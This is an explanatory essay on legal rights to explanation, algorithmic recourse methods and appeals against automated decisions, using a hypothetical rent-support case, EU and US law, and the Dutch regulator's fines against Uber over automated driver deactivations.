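The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It applies when a deployer has based a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right covers decisions in which a person took part, so an applicant would keep it even if a caseworker had carefully reviewed her case. Systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt.

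In other respects Article 86 gives her less than the GDPR. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes it as a fallback for cases that the GDPR's right does not cover, and says that the deployer does not have to explain the logic behind the decision. Dziennik.pl adds that she has no automatic right to source code or full technical documentation, although a vague statement that the decision rested on a statistical model would not satisfy the article. The office would probably have to mention arrears as a main element, but it is less clear that it would have to give the figure "2".

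It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. Read literally, the right to an explanation is in force, but the duty to tell people that AI was used is not yet.

There are two obstacles to relying on it now. The rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle, because it covers the whole regulation except the prohibitions, not just the postponed duties, and any high-risk system in use today could benefit from it. Dziennik.pl treats December 2027 as the date that matters and directs people to the GDPR,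 consumer law and administrative procedure until then. This seems the safer advice, although no court has yet ruled on the question.

The applicant received her refusal in March 2028, after the new date, but she still might not benefit. If the office had bought the score in 2025, the exemption could last until August 2030. Even if it had bought the score in January 2028, the exemption might still apply, because the preamble to the amending law applies it to every unit of a model that was already on the market. If another city had been using the same scoring tool since 2026, for example, the office would be exempt too.

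People who apply for consumer credit have a clearer right. SmarterArticles describes the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a credit check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a comprehensible explanation of its logic and its effect on the decision, and for a review by a person. Because the check only has to involve automated processing, these rights apply even if an employee signs off the result.

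### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders there have long had to give reasons for turning someone down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules under it, Regulation B, require those reasons to be specific, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, interpreted this to mean that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute and remains.

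Regulation B does not allow a lender to explain a refusal only by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the rent-support office were a lender, it could not just tell her "your score was below 6." "Income above €1,000" would be specific and true, and might well be enough, but it would not lead her to the missing document.

State laws go beyond credit. Colorado's new statute, which starts on 1 January 2027, requires explanations of consequential decisions. In September 2025, California's privacy agency finalised rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care. Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027. These businesses must give notice before they use the technology and, in many cases, let people opt out. On request, they must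 describe the technology's logic and how it led to the outcome for that person. This is close to what the applicant needs, but the state's privacy law covers businesses, so a city office would fall outside it.

### Do explanations inform people or quiet them?

All these laws are based on the assumption that explanations help people understand decisions and, where necessary, challenge them. Most experiments have instead measured whether explanations make people accept decisions.

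Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court using AI had ruled against them. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on a seven-point scale.

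| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Even after receiving an explanation, people's emotional trust stayed below the middle of the scale, and they still leaned towards appealing. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making participants feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier series of experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, similarly found that people saw a smaller fairness gap between AI and human judges when they could interpret the decisions.

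A favourable reading is that explanations spare people pointless appeals. Someone whom a court or office has correctly turned down gains nothing from months of worry about an appeal she will lose. If a clear letter persuades her that she would lose, and treats her as someone who deserves to know why, she is better off and staff have more time for other people's appeals.

The other reading is that explanations quiet objections whether or not the objections are justified. The experiment can't rule this out, because its participants were imagining a ruling and had no documents of their own to compare with the court's, so none could have discovered a lost file. If explanations quiet objections mainly by making people feel respected, a courteous letter about the applicant's income might calm her as effectively as one that revealed the missing month.

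The number of appeals does not show which reading is right. The rent-support office, for example, correctly refuses 5,000 people each month and wrongly refuses 200. Suppose 1 in 10 people in each group appeal if they get no explanation.

| Letter | Appeals from people refused correctly | Appeals from people refused wrongly | Total | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 500 | 20 | 520 | 4% |
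| Polite but vague explanation | 400 | 16 | 416 | 4% |
| Explanation with the number of months counted | 250 | 120 | 370 | 32% |

Both kinds of letter reduce appeals. The vague one discourages everyone equally, so 4 fewer people a month get their money. The specific one lets people who sent two documents see that the refusal was right and people who sent three see that it was wrong. The percentages are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by giving some participants a decision with a mistake in it and counting how many notice. Averaging people's intention to appeal does not show how many would notice a mistake if those people cannot know whether the ruling was correct.

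Another experiment suggests that more detail is not always better. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes a study in which researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia presented 1,107 delivery riders with a fine imposed by an AI system. Some riders read a general rule about late deliveries, while others read details of their own delivery, such as a delay of 3 minutes 15 seconds. Some also read how they could have avoided the fine. The personal details and the explanation of how to avoid the fine each made riders more willing to accept it, but riders who received both were more inclined to reject it. The researchers attributed this to mental overload.

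This complicates the court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a company that followed it would also combine the person's own data with what would have changed the result. But acceptance is the wrong goal if the fine was unjust. In the study's example, riders read that they could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders they could deliver on time, which puts the blame on the rider. A rider delayed by a slow restaurant would have good reason to reject that. If overload was the cause, though, it would also make decisions harder to contest, since people confused by a letter are unlikely to find the mistake in it.

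Evidence from real cases would settle more than imagined rulings can, but there is little of it in the justice system. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK research, found no study of how AI affected people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. The evaluations it reviewed had mostly asked the people who operate the systems.

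## Algorithmic recourse: what a person could change

Some of the delivery riders in the Australian experiment read how they could have avoided their fine. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse when software works it out from the model behind the decision. Recourse here means a change to a person's own data or circumstances that would turn a refusal into an acceptance, rather than its everyday meaning of somewhere to turn for help, such as a court.

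Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants "from a fixed model". Because the model is fixed, recourse differs from an explanation or an appeal, which a refused person might also ask for. An explanation gives her the reasons for a result, but she may be unable to do anything about them. In an appeal, she asks somebody to look at the decision again. With recourse, the model is treated as correct and the decision stands, so she has to change to get a different outcome.

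### Finding the cheapest change

The calculation behind algorithmic recourse started as a way to explain decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people a "counterfactual explanation", which tells them what would have had to be different for them to get another result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand a model with millions of settings to produce the explanation.

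Let x be the person's recorded data, f the model and y′ the result she wants. The software looks for a new set of data, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when x′ doesn't produce the result she wants. The second part, d, measures how far x′ is from her real data. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the software raises λ until the result is close enough to y′.

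The result depends on how d measures distance. If it simply added up the changes, a €100 change in income would count a hundred times as much as a change of one dependant. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data (its median absolute deviation). They tried different distances on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, one answer changed a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the scaled distance, the answer for the same student kept her average at 2.7 and raised her exam score.

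Ustun and colleagues turned this into a question about what a person can do:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a list of changes, and A(x) contains only the changes that are possible for this person, a requirement called actionability. She can't become younger, she can gain a PhD but not lose one, and she can't hold half a credit card. For models that add up weighted features, as the rent-support score does, Ustun and colleagues' software either finds the easiest change that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists. Wachter and colleagues' method can't prove that none exists, because its search may have missed one. Ustun and colleagues' software can also repeat the search to produce a list of options, which they would like lenders to include in refusal letters.

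Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, took into account that changing one thing about a person's situation can change others. In their example, a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times her savings is at least $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which makes $200,000. With the earlier methods, the advice would be to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of only $10,000 would also add $3,000 to her savings, bringing her to exactly $225,000. Ignoring such effects can also make advice fail. For example, a farming team that moves its rice fields uphill for a better yield will also have colder fields, so the yield may not improve.

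Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the smallest change in the data, and run the model on the data as they would be after the action has taken effect. They compared the methods on 50 people whom a model had rated as bad credit risks, using German loan data. The earlier approach gave advice that required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another. It advised a 32-year-old man to wait six years, whereas their method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less. If their assumptions about cause and effect are right, their method can't require more effort than the earlier one, so the experiment measures only the size of the difference. They chose those assumptions themselves and estimated the equations for them from the same kind of data, and none of the 50 people acted on the advice.

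### Solving the rent-support case

The applicant's recorded score is 5 and she needs 6. Suppose the typical spread among applicants is 1 month of arrears, 1 dependant and €400 of income, and the office records income in steps of €100.

| Change | New score | Cost by spread in the data | Days until she could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more documented month of arrears | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| One more dependant | 6 | 1 | About 270 |
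| €100 less income a month | 6 | 0.25 | About 30 |

If the office measures the difficulty of a change by the spread in the data, its letter will advise the applicant to earn €100 less. If it measures difficulty in days, its letter will advise her to prove another month of arrears. Both letters would be correct about the formula, and she would not know that the office had chosen between them.

The income advice would do harm because it is plausible. If rent support were worth €300 a month, she could give up a shift, lose €100 in wages and still be €200 better off. She would have no reason to look for a missing document, and she would give up wages to qualify for money the office already owed her.

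Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss advice to earn less as the standard example of what no explanation should recommend. They think it unrealistic that a credit model would learn to reward a lower income, but means-tested benefits do so by design. Credit models can also produce odd advice. Ustun and colleagues list the options one of their models gave a typical 28-year-old, including making one more payment 60 to 89 days late.

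The office could use A(x) to rule out lower incomes and extra dependants, which would leave only arrears, but this would help this applicant only by luck. For a tenant who really is two months behind, "one more month of arrears" is advice to stop paying the rent. The score measures need, so most ways of raising it make the tenant worse off. Adding cause and effect to the calculation would not solve this. A tenant who earned €100 less might fall another month behind, which would lift her score from 5 to 8, so the calculation would rate the harmful advice to earn less as even more effective.

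Ustun and colleagues argue that models should offer recourse in allocating social services as well as in lending and hiring. Recourse makes sense in lending because an applicant who pays off a debt usually improves both her score and her finances. But the rent-support office could not decently recommend any of the three changes to the 5,000 people it correctly refuses each month.

A more basic problem for the applicant whose document went missing is that recourse takes her data, like the model, as given. The software starts from the office's record of her, which shows two months of arrears. If it started from her real circumstances, it would calculate that she already scores 7 and doesn't need to change anything.

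Wachter and colleagues also wanted counterfactuals to help people check their data for mistakes and contest decisions, which would serve her better than advice on changing future decisions. A counterfactual's distance from the recorded data can even be read as a rough guess about where errors lie, since small errors are more likely than large ones. Read this way, the advice about income would prompt her to check the figure of €1,100, which she would find correct. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and if the letter listed all three, she would notice that one of the changes had already happened.

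Most tools are not set up for this. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes reasons necessary for a different result from reasons sufficient for one, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons for a single case. Any one of the three changes would be sufficient for the applicant, so a tool that gives only the smallest can be accurate and still leave out the one she needs.

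### When no change is enough

Choices that developers make for other reasons affect how many people have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained versions of a model on data about 30,000 credit card customers to predict who would miss a payment. They assumed that people could change their spending, payments and education, but not their age, marital status or credit history. The versions differed in how strongly training pushed them to use fewer features. Their accuracy was similar, but the versions that kept more features gave every refused person a way to qualify, while some of the sparser ones left people with none.

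People also had to change more to qualify. Ustun and colleagues measure this in percentiles. The median person at first had to move at least 20 percentiles on some feature, and this rose to 39. By repeating the calculation with different features held fixed, they traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan. If a developer recorded recent defaults instead, an old default would stop counting against people.

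Ustun and colleagues also tested the effect of missing data. Young adults often lack the credit history to get loans, so lenders have few records from which to learn about them. The researchers trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35, and set both to approve 10% of applicants. The two formulas would look equally transparent, but to qualify, the median young adult refused by the first model would have to move 14 percentile points on some feature. Under the second model, the median was 66 points, for example from the 20th percentile to the 86th.

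These figures come from models that the researchers built on public datasets, and they depend on assumptions about what people can change. They still give a city reason to ask a provider, before buying a scoring tool, what share of refused people would have no way to qualify and how that share differs between groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reviews several methods for building recourse into a model during development, before anyone has been refused.

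A lack of recourse is not always a fault. Ustun and colleagues accept that features a person cannot change can make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate, and few people would object that a 30-year-old can do nothing to qualify for a pension. A person without recourse still benefits from being told, because she can stop reapplying and look elsewhere.

The case is different when the fixed feature is legally protected. In Wachter and colleagues' test on law students, the five printed examples included two Black students, and the answer for each of them involved being white. Neither could act on that, but both would want to know it because it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Listing only changes a person can make would remove this answer. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice limited to easy changes can hide the influence of characteristics like race and persuade people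 that they were refused for something under their control.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) uses such answers to look for discrimination. His software changes a candidate's sex, race and age group to those of the favoured group, scores the candidate again and flags any decision that changes. He tested it on census records that stood in for job applications. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the software ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group. These figures favour his software, because he counts someone as harmed when the same substitution changes the outcome. But his approach would give a rejected candidate a reason to question her own result, which New York's group ratios don't.

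An organisation needs to run the counterfactual calculation twice, once holding constant the features a person cannot change, to find changes it can recommend, and once letting those features vary, to check for discrimination. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on, so one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

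### Advice that expires

If the applicant spends three months following the office's advice, she needs the model to be the same when she comes back, but lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession. Barocas and colleagues add that the advice itself may make retraining necessary if enough borrowers follow it to change the patterns in the data.

Suppose the office raises its pass mark from 6 to 7. A tenant who had cut her income by €100 a month to reach 6 would be refused again, while one who had proved a third month of arrears would still pass with 7. The least demanding change usually takes a person just over the pass mark, so it is also the most likely to stop being enough when the mark rises.

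Some recourse methods leave a margin so that their advice can still work after a model is updated. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) put 27 recourse methods through a common test, with up to 50 refused cases for each combination of method, model and dataset. To imitate an update, it took seven methods meant to withstand such changes, calculated their advice with a model based on one set of German loan data, and checked that advice against a model based on another set. When the model was a neural network, the share of advice that worked both before and after the switch ranged from 34% to 100%.

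| Method | Worked before the switch | Worked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% |

An office could not just choose the top method, because LARR produced no working advice for a neural network on another dataset, about whether US defendants reoffend. Advice that lasts also tends to require more changes. On the reoffending data, ROAR changed all seven features, whereas simpler methods often changed one. Ahmed and colleagues describe such a list as overwhelming for the recipient. Their benchmark counts advice as working if it changes the model's answer, whether or not anyone could follow it. For example, it treats criminal history as something a defendant can change, though few can.

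Advice can fail even if nobody deliberately updates the model. Several models may fit the same data almost equally well, and the developer's choice among them may be close to chance. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) note in *ElliCE* that advice valid for one of these models may fail under another. Their method looks for changes a person could make that would work across a region of near-equal models, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee for that region. The guarantee would not cover a deliberate change to the decision rule, such as a city council voting to raise the pass mark.

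The law could also address this problem. As Barocas and colleagues report, Wachter and colleagues would have it treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had changed since. A lender could object that it replaced the old model because that model misjudged who would repay. Putting a time limit on the promise would meet much of that objection. If the rent-support office honoured its letters for six months, it would carry the risk of its own changes, which it can plan for in a way that a tenant can't.

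### Advice and gaming

Suppose the applicant follows the income advice by asking her employer to pay €100 of her March wages in April. Her recorded income for March falls to €1,000 and her score rises to 6. She earns the same over the year, so her need for support hasn't changed. The office might call this gaming, even though she followed the advice in its letter.

Much of the research on recourse sets aside the problem of gaming. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that work on borrowers and banks has assumed that applicants act truthfully, without gaming or false reports. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as one case of a wider mismatch, in which people change a feature in ways the organisation did not have in mind.

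An organisation can respond by keeping its advice vague, which hurts everyone, or by using features that are harder to change on paper alone. For example, averaging income over a year would make delaying wages almost useless. Ustun and colleagues suggest a way to find weak features before release. A lender could compare how hard it is to qualify by changing only features that really affect repayment, such as income, with how hard it is when applicants can also change something superficial, such as their social media presence. If the superficial route is much easier, the model has a problem, even if the lender never gives anyone advice.

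### The objection that features are not actions

Barocas and colleagues' main objection is that a model's features, such as income and length of employment, don't correspond neatly to actions people can take, such as changing jobs. The problem would remain even if every applicant were honest and every model stayed the same. A letter that specifies the income a refused borrower needs could mislead her whether she changes jobs or waits for a raise. If she takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her length of employment drops to zero, and the lender could refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, both features improve, and she may qualify with a smaller increase than the letter specified.

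They also question the cost functions. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while another's might make it $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for her. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in a worse one to lengthen her employment. To advise her well, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which most people would not want their lender to know. The lender also has its own interests, and could give advice that leads to a high-interest loan when other steps would have led to a cheaper one.

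Karimi and colleagues' method solves part of this problem because it can follow the effect of one change on other features, as when a higher salary adds to savings. It does not yet cover the borrower's new job, because it assumes that each action directly changes one feature, and a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues give this example themselves and leave it to later work. Their method also needs an accurate account of cause and effect in people's lives, and Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models because they are hard to build. Ustun and colleagues offer a simpler precaution for people who change something the advice left out. The letter could list the features that must stay the same, or recommend slightly more than the minimum change. A borrower who knew that her length of employment counted would at least think carefully before changing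 jobs.

Other papers try to make the advice easier to act on. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) proposes telling people how to reach the new values as well as what they are. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) replaces the fixed target with a direction, and a person can ask for a new direction after each step. This suits people who can't hit an exact figure. It also lets the advice take account of side effects, but only once they have happened, so it would not warn the borrower before she left her old job.

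The organisation does not learn from any of these replies what the person wants or can afford. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the law could require organisations to give advice in the person's best interests, as it does for lawyers and some financial advisers. They also want organisations to disclose how they generate their advice. The rent-support office would then have to state that it chose the income change because it measured the difficulty of each change by the spread in the data, and a tenant's adviser would know to ask about the alternatives.

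They also called for research on what people do with such advice, starting with records of how refused applicants later succeeded. The experiments by Ustun, Karimi and Ahmed and their colleagues don't fill that gap, because they calculate advice from datasets and check it against a model. Studies with participants have tended to measure opinions. The online study behind *Directive Explanations* measured how people perceived the advice. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation seems, but according to its limitations section, it does not test whether people could understand and carry out the steps. A method can therefore score well on all of these tests even if nobody has got a loan by following its advice.

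A person knows most about how hard each change would be for her, which is an argument for letting her explore the options herself. Barocas and colleagues mention interactive tools, such as the credit score simulator offered by the American company Credit Karma, which let people change their details and see the effect. They doubt that many firms would allow free exploration, because people could work out the model from enough queries. This is a real concern in lending. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt in Germany to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score.

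A city has less reason to hide a three-input rule that decides who gets public money. If the office put a calculator on its website, the applicant could enter three months of arrears, two dependants and €1,100, and get a score of 7. This would be more useful to her than being told the easiest change that would alter the decision, because the calculator would use what she knows about herself instead of what the form saved. She would see that the 7 differs from the 5 in her letter, and would need somebody at the office to look at the third document.

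## Appeals: who asks for review and what happens

An applicant who used the office's calculator and found that she should score 7 would still have a letter refusing her rent support. She would have to appeal to someone at the office with the power to change the decision.

### What an appeal needs

An appeal that could correct her refusal has five parts:

1. a channel, meaning a form, address or counter that takes her request to someone who will deal with it;
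2. a deadline that leaves her time to prepare, and another for the office's reply;
3. access to the evidence, for her and for the reviewer;
4. a reviewer who is free to decide otherwise;
5. an answer that gives reasons.

New York's 311 line was supposed to take complaints about hiring tools, but most of the auditors' test calls about them never reached the right department. Deadlines also tend to favour the organisation. The office might give the applicant 30 days to appeal and set itself no time limit for deciding. Her rent is still due every month, so a correct decision after half a year could come too late for her to keep her home.

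If the reviewer uses the same file as the caseworker, it will contain the same two documents and the score will be 5 again, however careful the reviewer is. To get a different result, the applicant has to add her own copy of the third document, and she will think of doing so only if she knows that the office counted two.

The reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she sends. Reviewers would have to confirm the refusal if the office's rules let them check only whether the score adds up. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that people who assess an algorithm's result must have genuine authority to overrule it and use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Even with that authority, reviewers may still defer to the score.

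Reasons help a person whose appeal is dismissed decide what to do next. A reply such as "we have two proofs of arrears, for January and February" would prompt her to send March's again, whereas "Appeal dismissed" would not. An ombudsman or a court could also check the stated reason against the file.

### The case for a right to contest

An organisation that offers appeals voluntarily can stop offering them. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, American law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have a legal right to challenge significant AI decisions about them. Most American proposals at the time relied on governing whole systems, often before release. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right in addition to that governance.

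Advocates of a right to appeal AI decisions base it on due process, which requires a government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. Lawyers usually defend due process on the grounds that the person affected knows facts the official doesn't and deserves a say in what happens to her. Both reasons apply whether a person or a program made the decision. But the constitutional principle binds only public bodies, so a right against a bank or an employer would need legislation.

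The GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions but gives little detail on how. Kaminski and Urban therefore compare existing procedures for disputes. They ask whether the law sets out detailed steps or only a general standard, and whether it also defines the right outcome. One of their examples is the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers errors on credit card bills. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount, which gives it a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

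A similar rule for rent support would make the office pay while it considered an appeal. But all 5,000 people whom the office correctly refuses each month would then have a reason to appeal, and the office would struggle to recover the money from them. It could limit provisional payments to people who say a particular document is missing and send a copy, which would cover the applicant and few others.

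In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw examined welfare claims and argued that appeals were a poor way to make an agency accurate, because claimants have to start them. He wanted agencies to check the quality of their own decisions. A right to contest leaves the person harmed by a fault to suspect it, prove it and pursue it, often when she is short of money and time.

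### Twenty corrections and 180 mistakes

If an office refuses 5,200 people, 200 of them wrongly, and 1 in 10 of those refused appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong, reviewers will receive 520 appeals. Even if they decide every appeal correctly, only 20 (3.8%) will succeed. The other 180 wrong refusals will stand because nobody appealed them, and the office can truthfully announce that its reviewers confirmed more than 96% of the decisions they looked at.

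If everyone is equally likely to appeal, the 3.8% success rate is also the share of all refusals that are wrong. A manager who applied it to all 5,200 refusals would find about 200 mistakes, and would know that about 180 people were still owed money. But someone has to do this calculation, and it works only if the people who appeal resemble those who don't. If they differ, the success rate can be very different.

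| Who appeals | Appeals | Successful | Success rate | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everyone refused | 520 | 20 | 3.8% | 180 |
| 10% of those wrongly refused, 0.1% of the rest | 25 | 20 | 80% | 180 |
| 60% of those wrongly refused, 2% of the rest | 220 | 120 | 55% | 80 |

Both offices in these examples made 200 mistakes and corrected 20 of them, but the one where 80% of appeals succeeded seems careless and the one where 3.8% succeeded seems reliable. Interpreting the success rate requires the number of people who appealed and, if available, the number who had grounds to.

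Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. The form wrongly refuses 40 people in group A and 160 in group B. If group B includes more people who read the office's language poorly or can't take a morning off work, perhaps 8 of the 40 would appeal and only 12 of the 160. Once reviewers corrected those 20 mistakes, 32 would remain in group A and 148 in group B. Group B would go from having four times as many mistakes as group A to more than four and a half times as many, even though reviewers treated every appeal fairly.

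These numbers support Mashaw on accuracy. But an applicant who needs this month's rent can't wait for the office to improve its quality checks, and Kaminski and Urban propose the right in addition to such checks. The objection about the burden is harder to answer, because even with a simple form she still has to notice the mistake. One answer is to let a union or a charity do much of the work. At half an hour each, 520 appeals would take the office's staff about 260 hours a month, but an organization that had seen ten similar cases could bring them together and might spot the pattern.

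### The drivers against Uber

A union, a human rights group and a small association did this kind of work for French Uber drivers. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* describes how it began with Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. He worked up to 70 hours a week, sometimes for less than €6 an hour, and could not understand why other drivers earned more. He asked Uber for all the data it held about him, but says the company refused or only partly met each request. In 2019 he and his union organised protests across France. He says Uber then disconnected him without explanation, and he suspected that software had made the decision.

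Ben Ali turned to the French data protection authority, CNIL, and to Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who founded PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data. Dehaye told Swissinfo that it was hard even to find out where to send a formal request, and that "there was always something missing" from the replies. After months of pressure and a trip to Uber's European headquarters in Amsterdam, the drivers obtained data that included how long each had waited for a ride, where they had been before accepting it and how many rides they had rejected. Dehaye concluded that Uber's software helped set fares and allocate rides, and could play a part in disconnecting drivers. Uber says it is "completely false" that it adjusts the prices or rides it offers according to a driver's individual behaviour.

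In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €10 million in a case about drivers' trouble with data requests. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the authority found that the form for requesting data was hard to reach in the app and that Uber's replies were not comprehensible. In its decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the authority adds that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English, so a French driver who had finally obtained her data might have been unable to read the notes explaining it. Nairametrics' *uber fined e10 million for violating privacy of drivers* (2024) quotes the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that people who don't know how an organisation handles their data can't tell whether it is treating them unfairly.

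The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021, while PersonalData.IO's press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates it to 2019. Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator investigated, in cooperation with CNIL.

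| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Uber disconnects Ben Ali |
| 2020 | CNIL receives the collective complaint |
| 2021 | By its own account, Uber stops its automated suspensions for suspected fraud |
| 2022 | By its own account, Uber stops deactivating drivers because of ratings |
| December 2023 | Fine of €10 million over information and access to data |
| July 2024 | Fine of €290 million over transfers of drivers' data to the United States |
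| August 2026 | Fine of €824,990,000 over automated deactivations |

### What the regulator found

In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published a summary of the third decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged suspected fraud or if customers' reviews were too low. If the low reviews persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were shut out.

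According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips that drivers did not intend to complete. A driver could have an innocent explanation for either. For example, a road might be closed or a passenger might ask for a different route, but the software would record only the detour.

The Dutch regulator found that Uber had broken the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being", according to PPC Land. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) points out that drivers who didn't know that software had closed their accounts could not meaningfully contest what it had done.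 PersonalData.IO says its research showed that drivers had no warning and no opportunity to appeal at all.

### Uber's defence

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. It disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to the Reuters report, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to dispute a suspension. A spokesperson quoted in the Associated Press story carried by WPXI said the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The violations have stopped, according to the summary of the decision. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) gives Uber's dates for the end of each practice.

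The regulator and Uber disagree most directly about permanent deactivations for low ratings. The regulator says a computer sometimes made these decisions, and Uber says a person always did. The answer depends on what employees did before they closed each account, and even an employee's click might not be enough to show that a person made the decision. In a separate case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers accused of fraud had been little more than symbolic.

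Uber also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This is a fair point about the fine, because regulators must consider the number of people affected when they set one. But the figure covers only one year and one reason, and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. Enforcement Tracker lists about 120,000 drivers at the time of the breaches in the €10 million case. The 126 are about 1 in 950 of that number, so their deactivations would hardly show in Uber's own performance figures, even though each of them lost their income from the platform.

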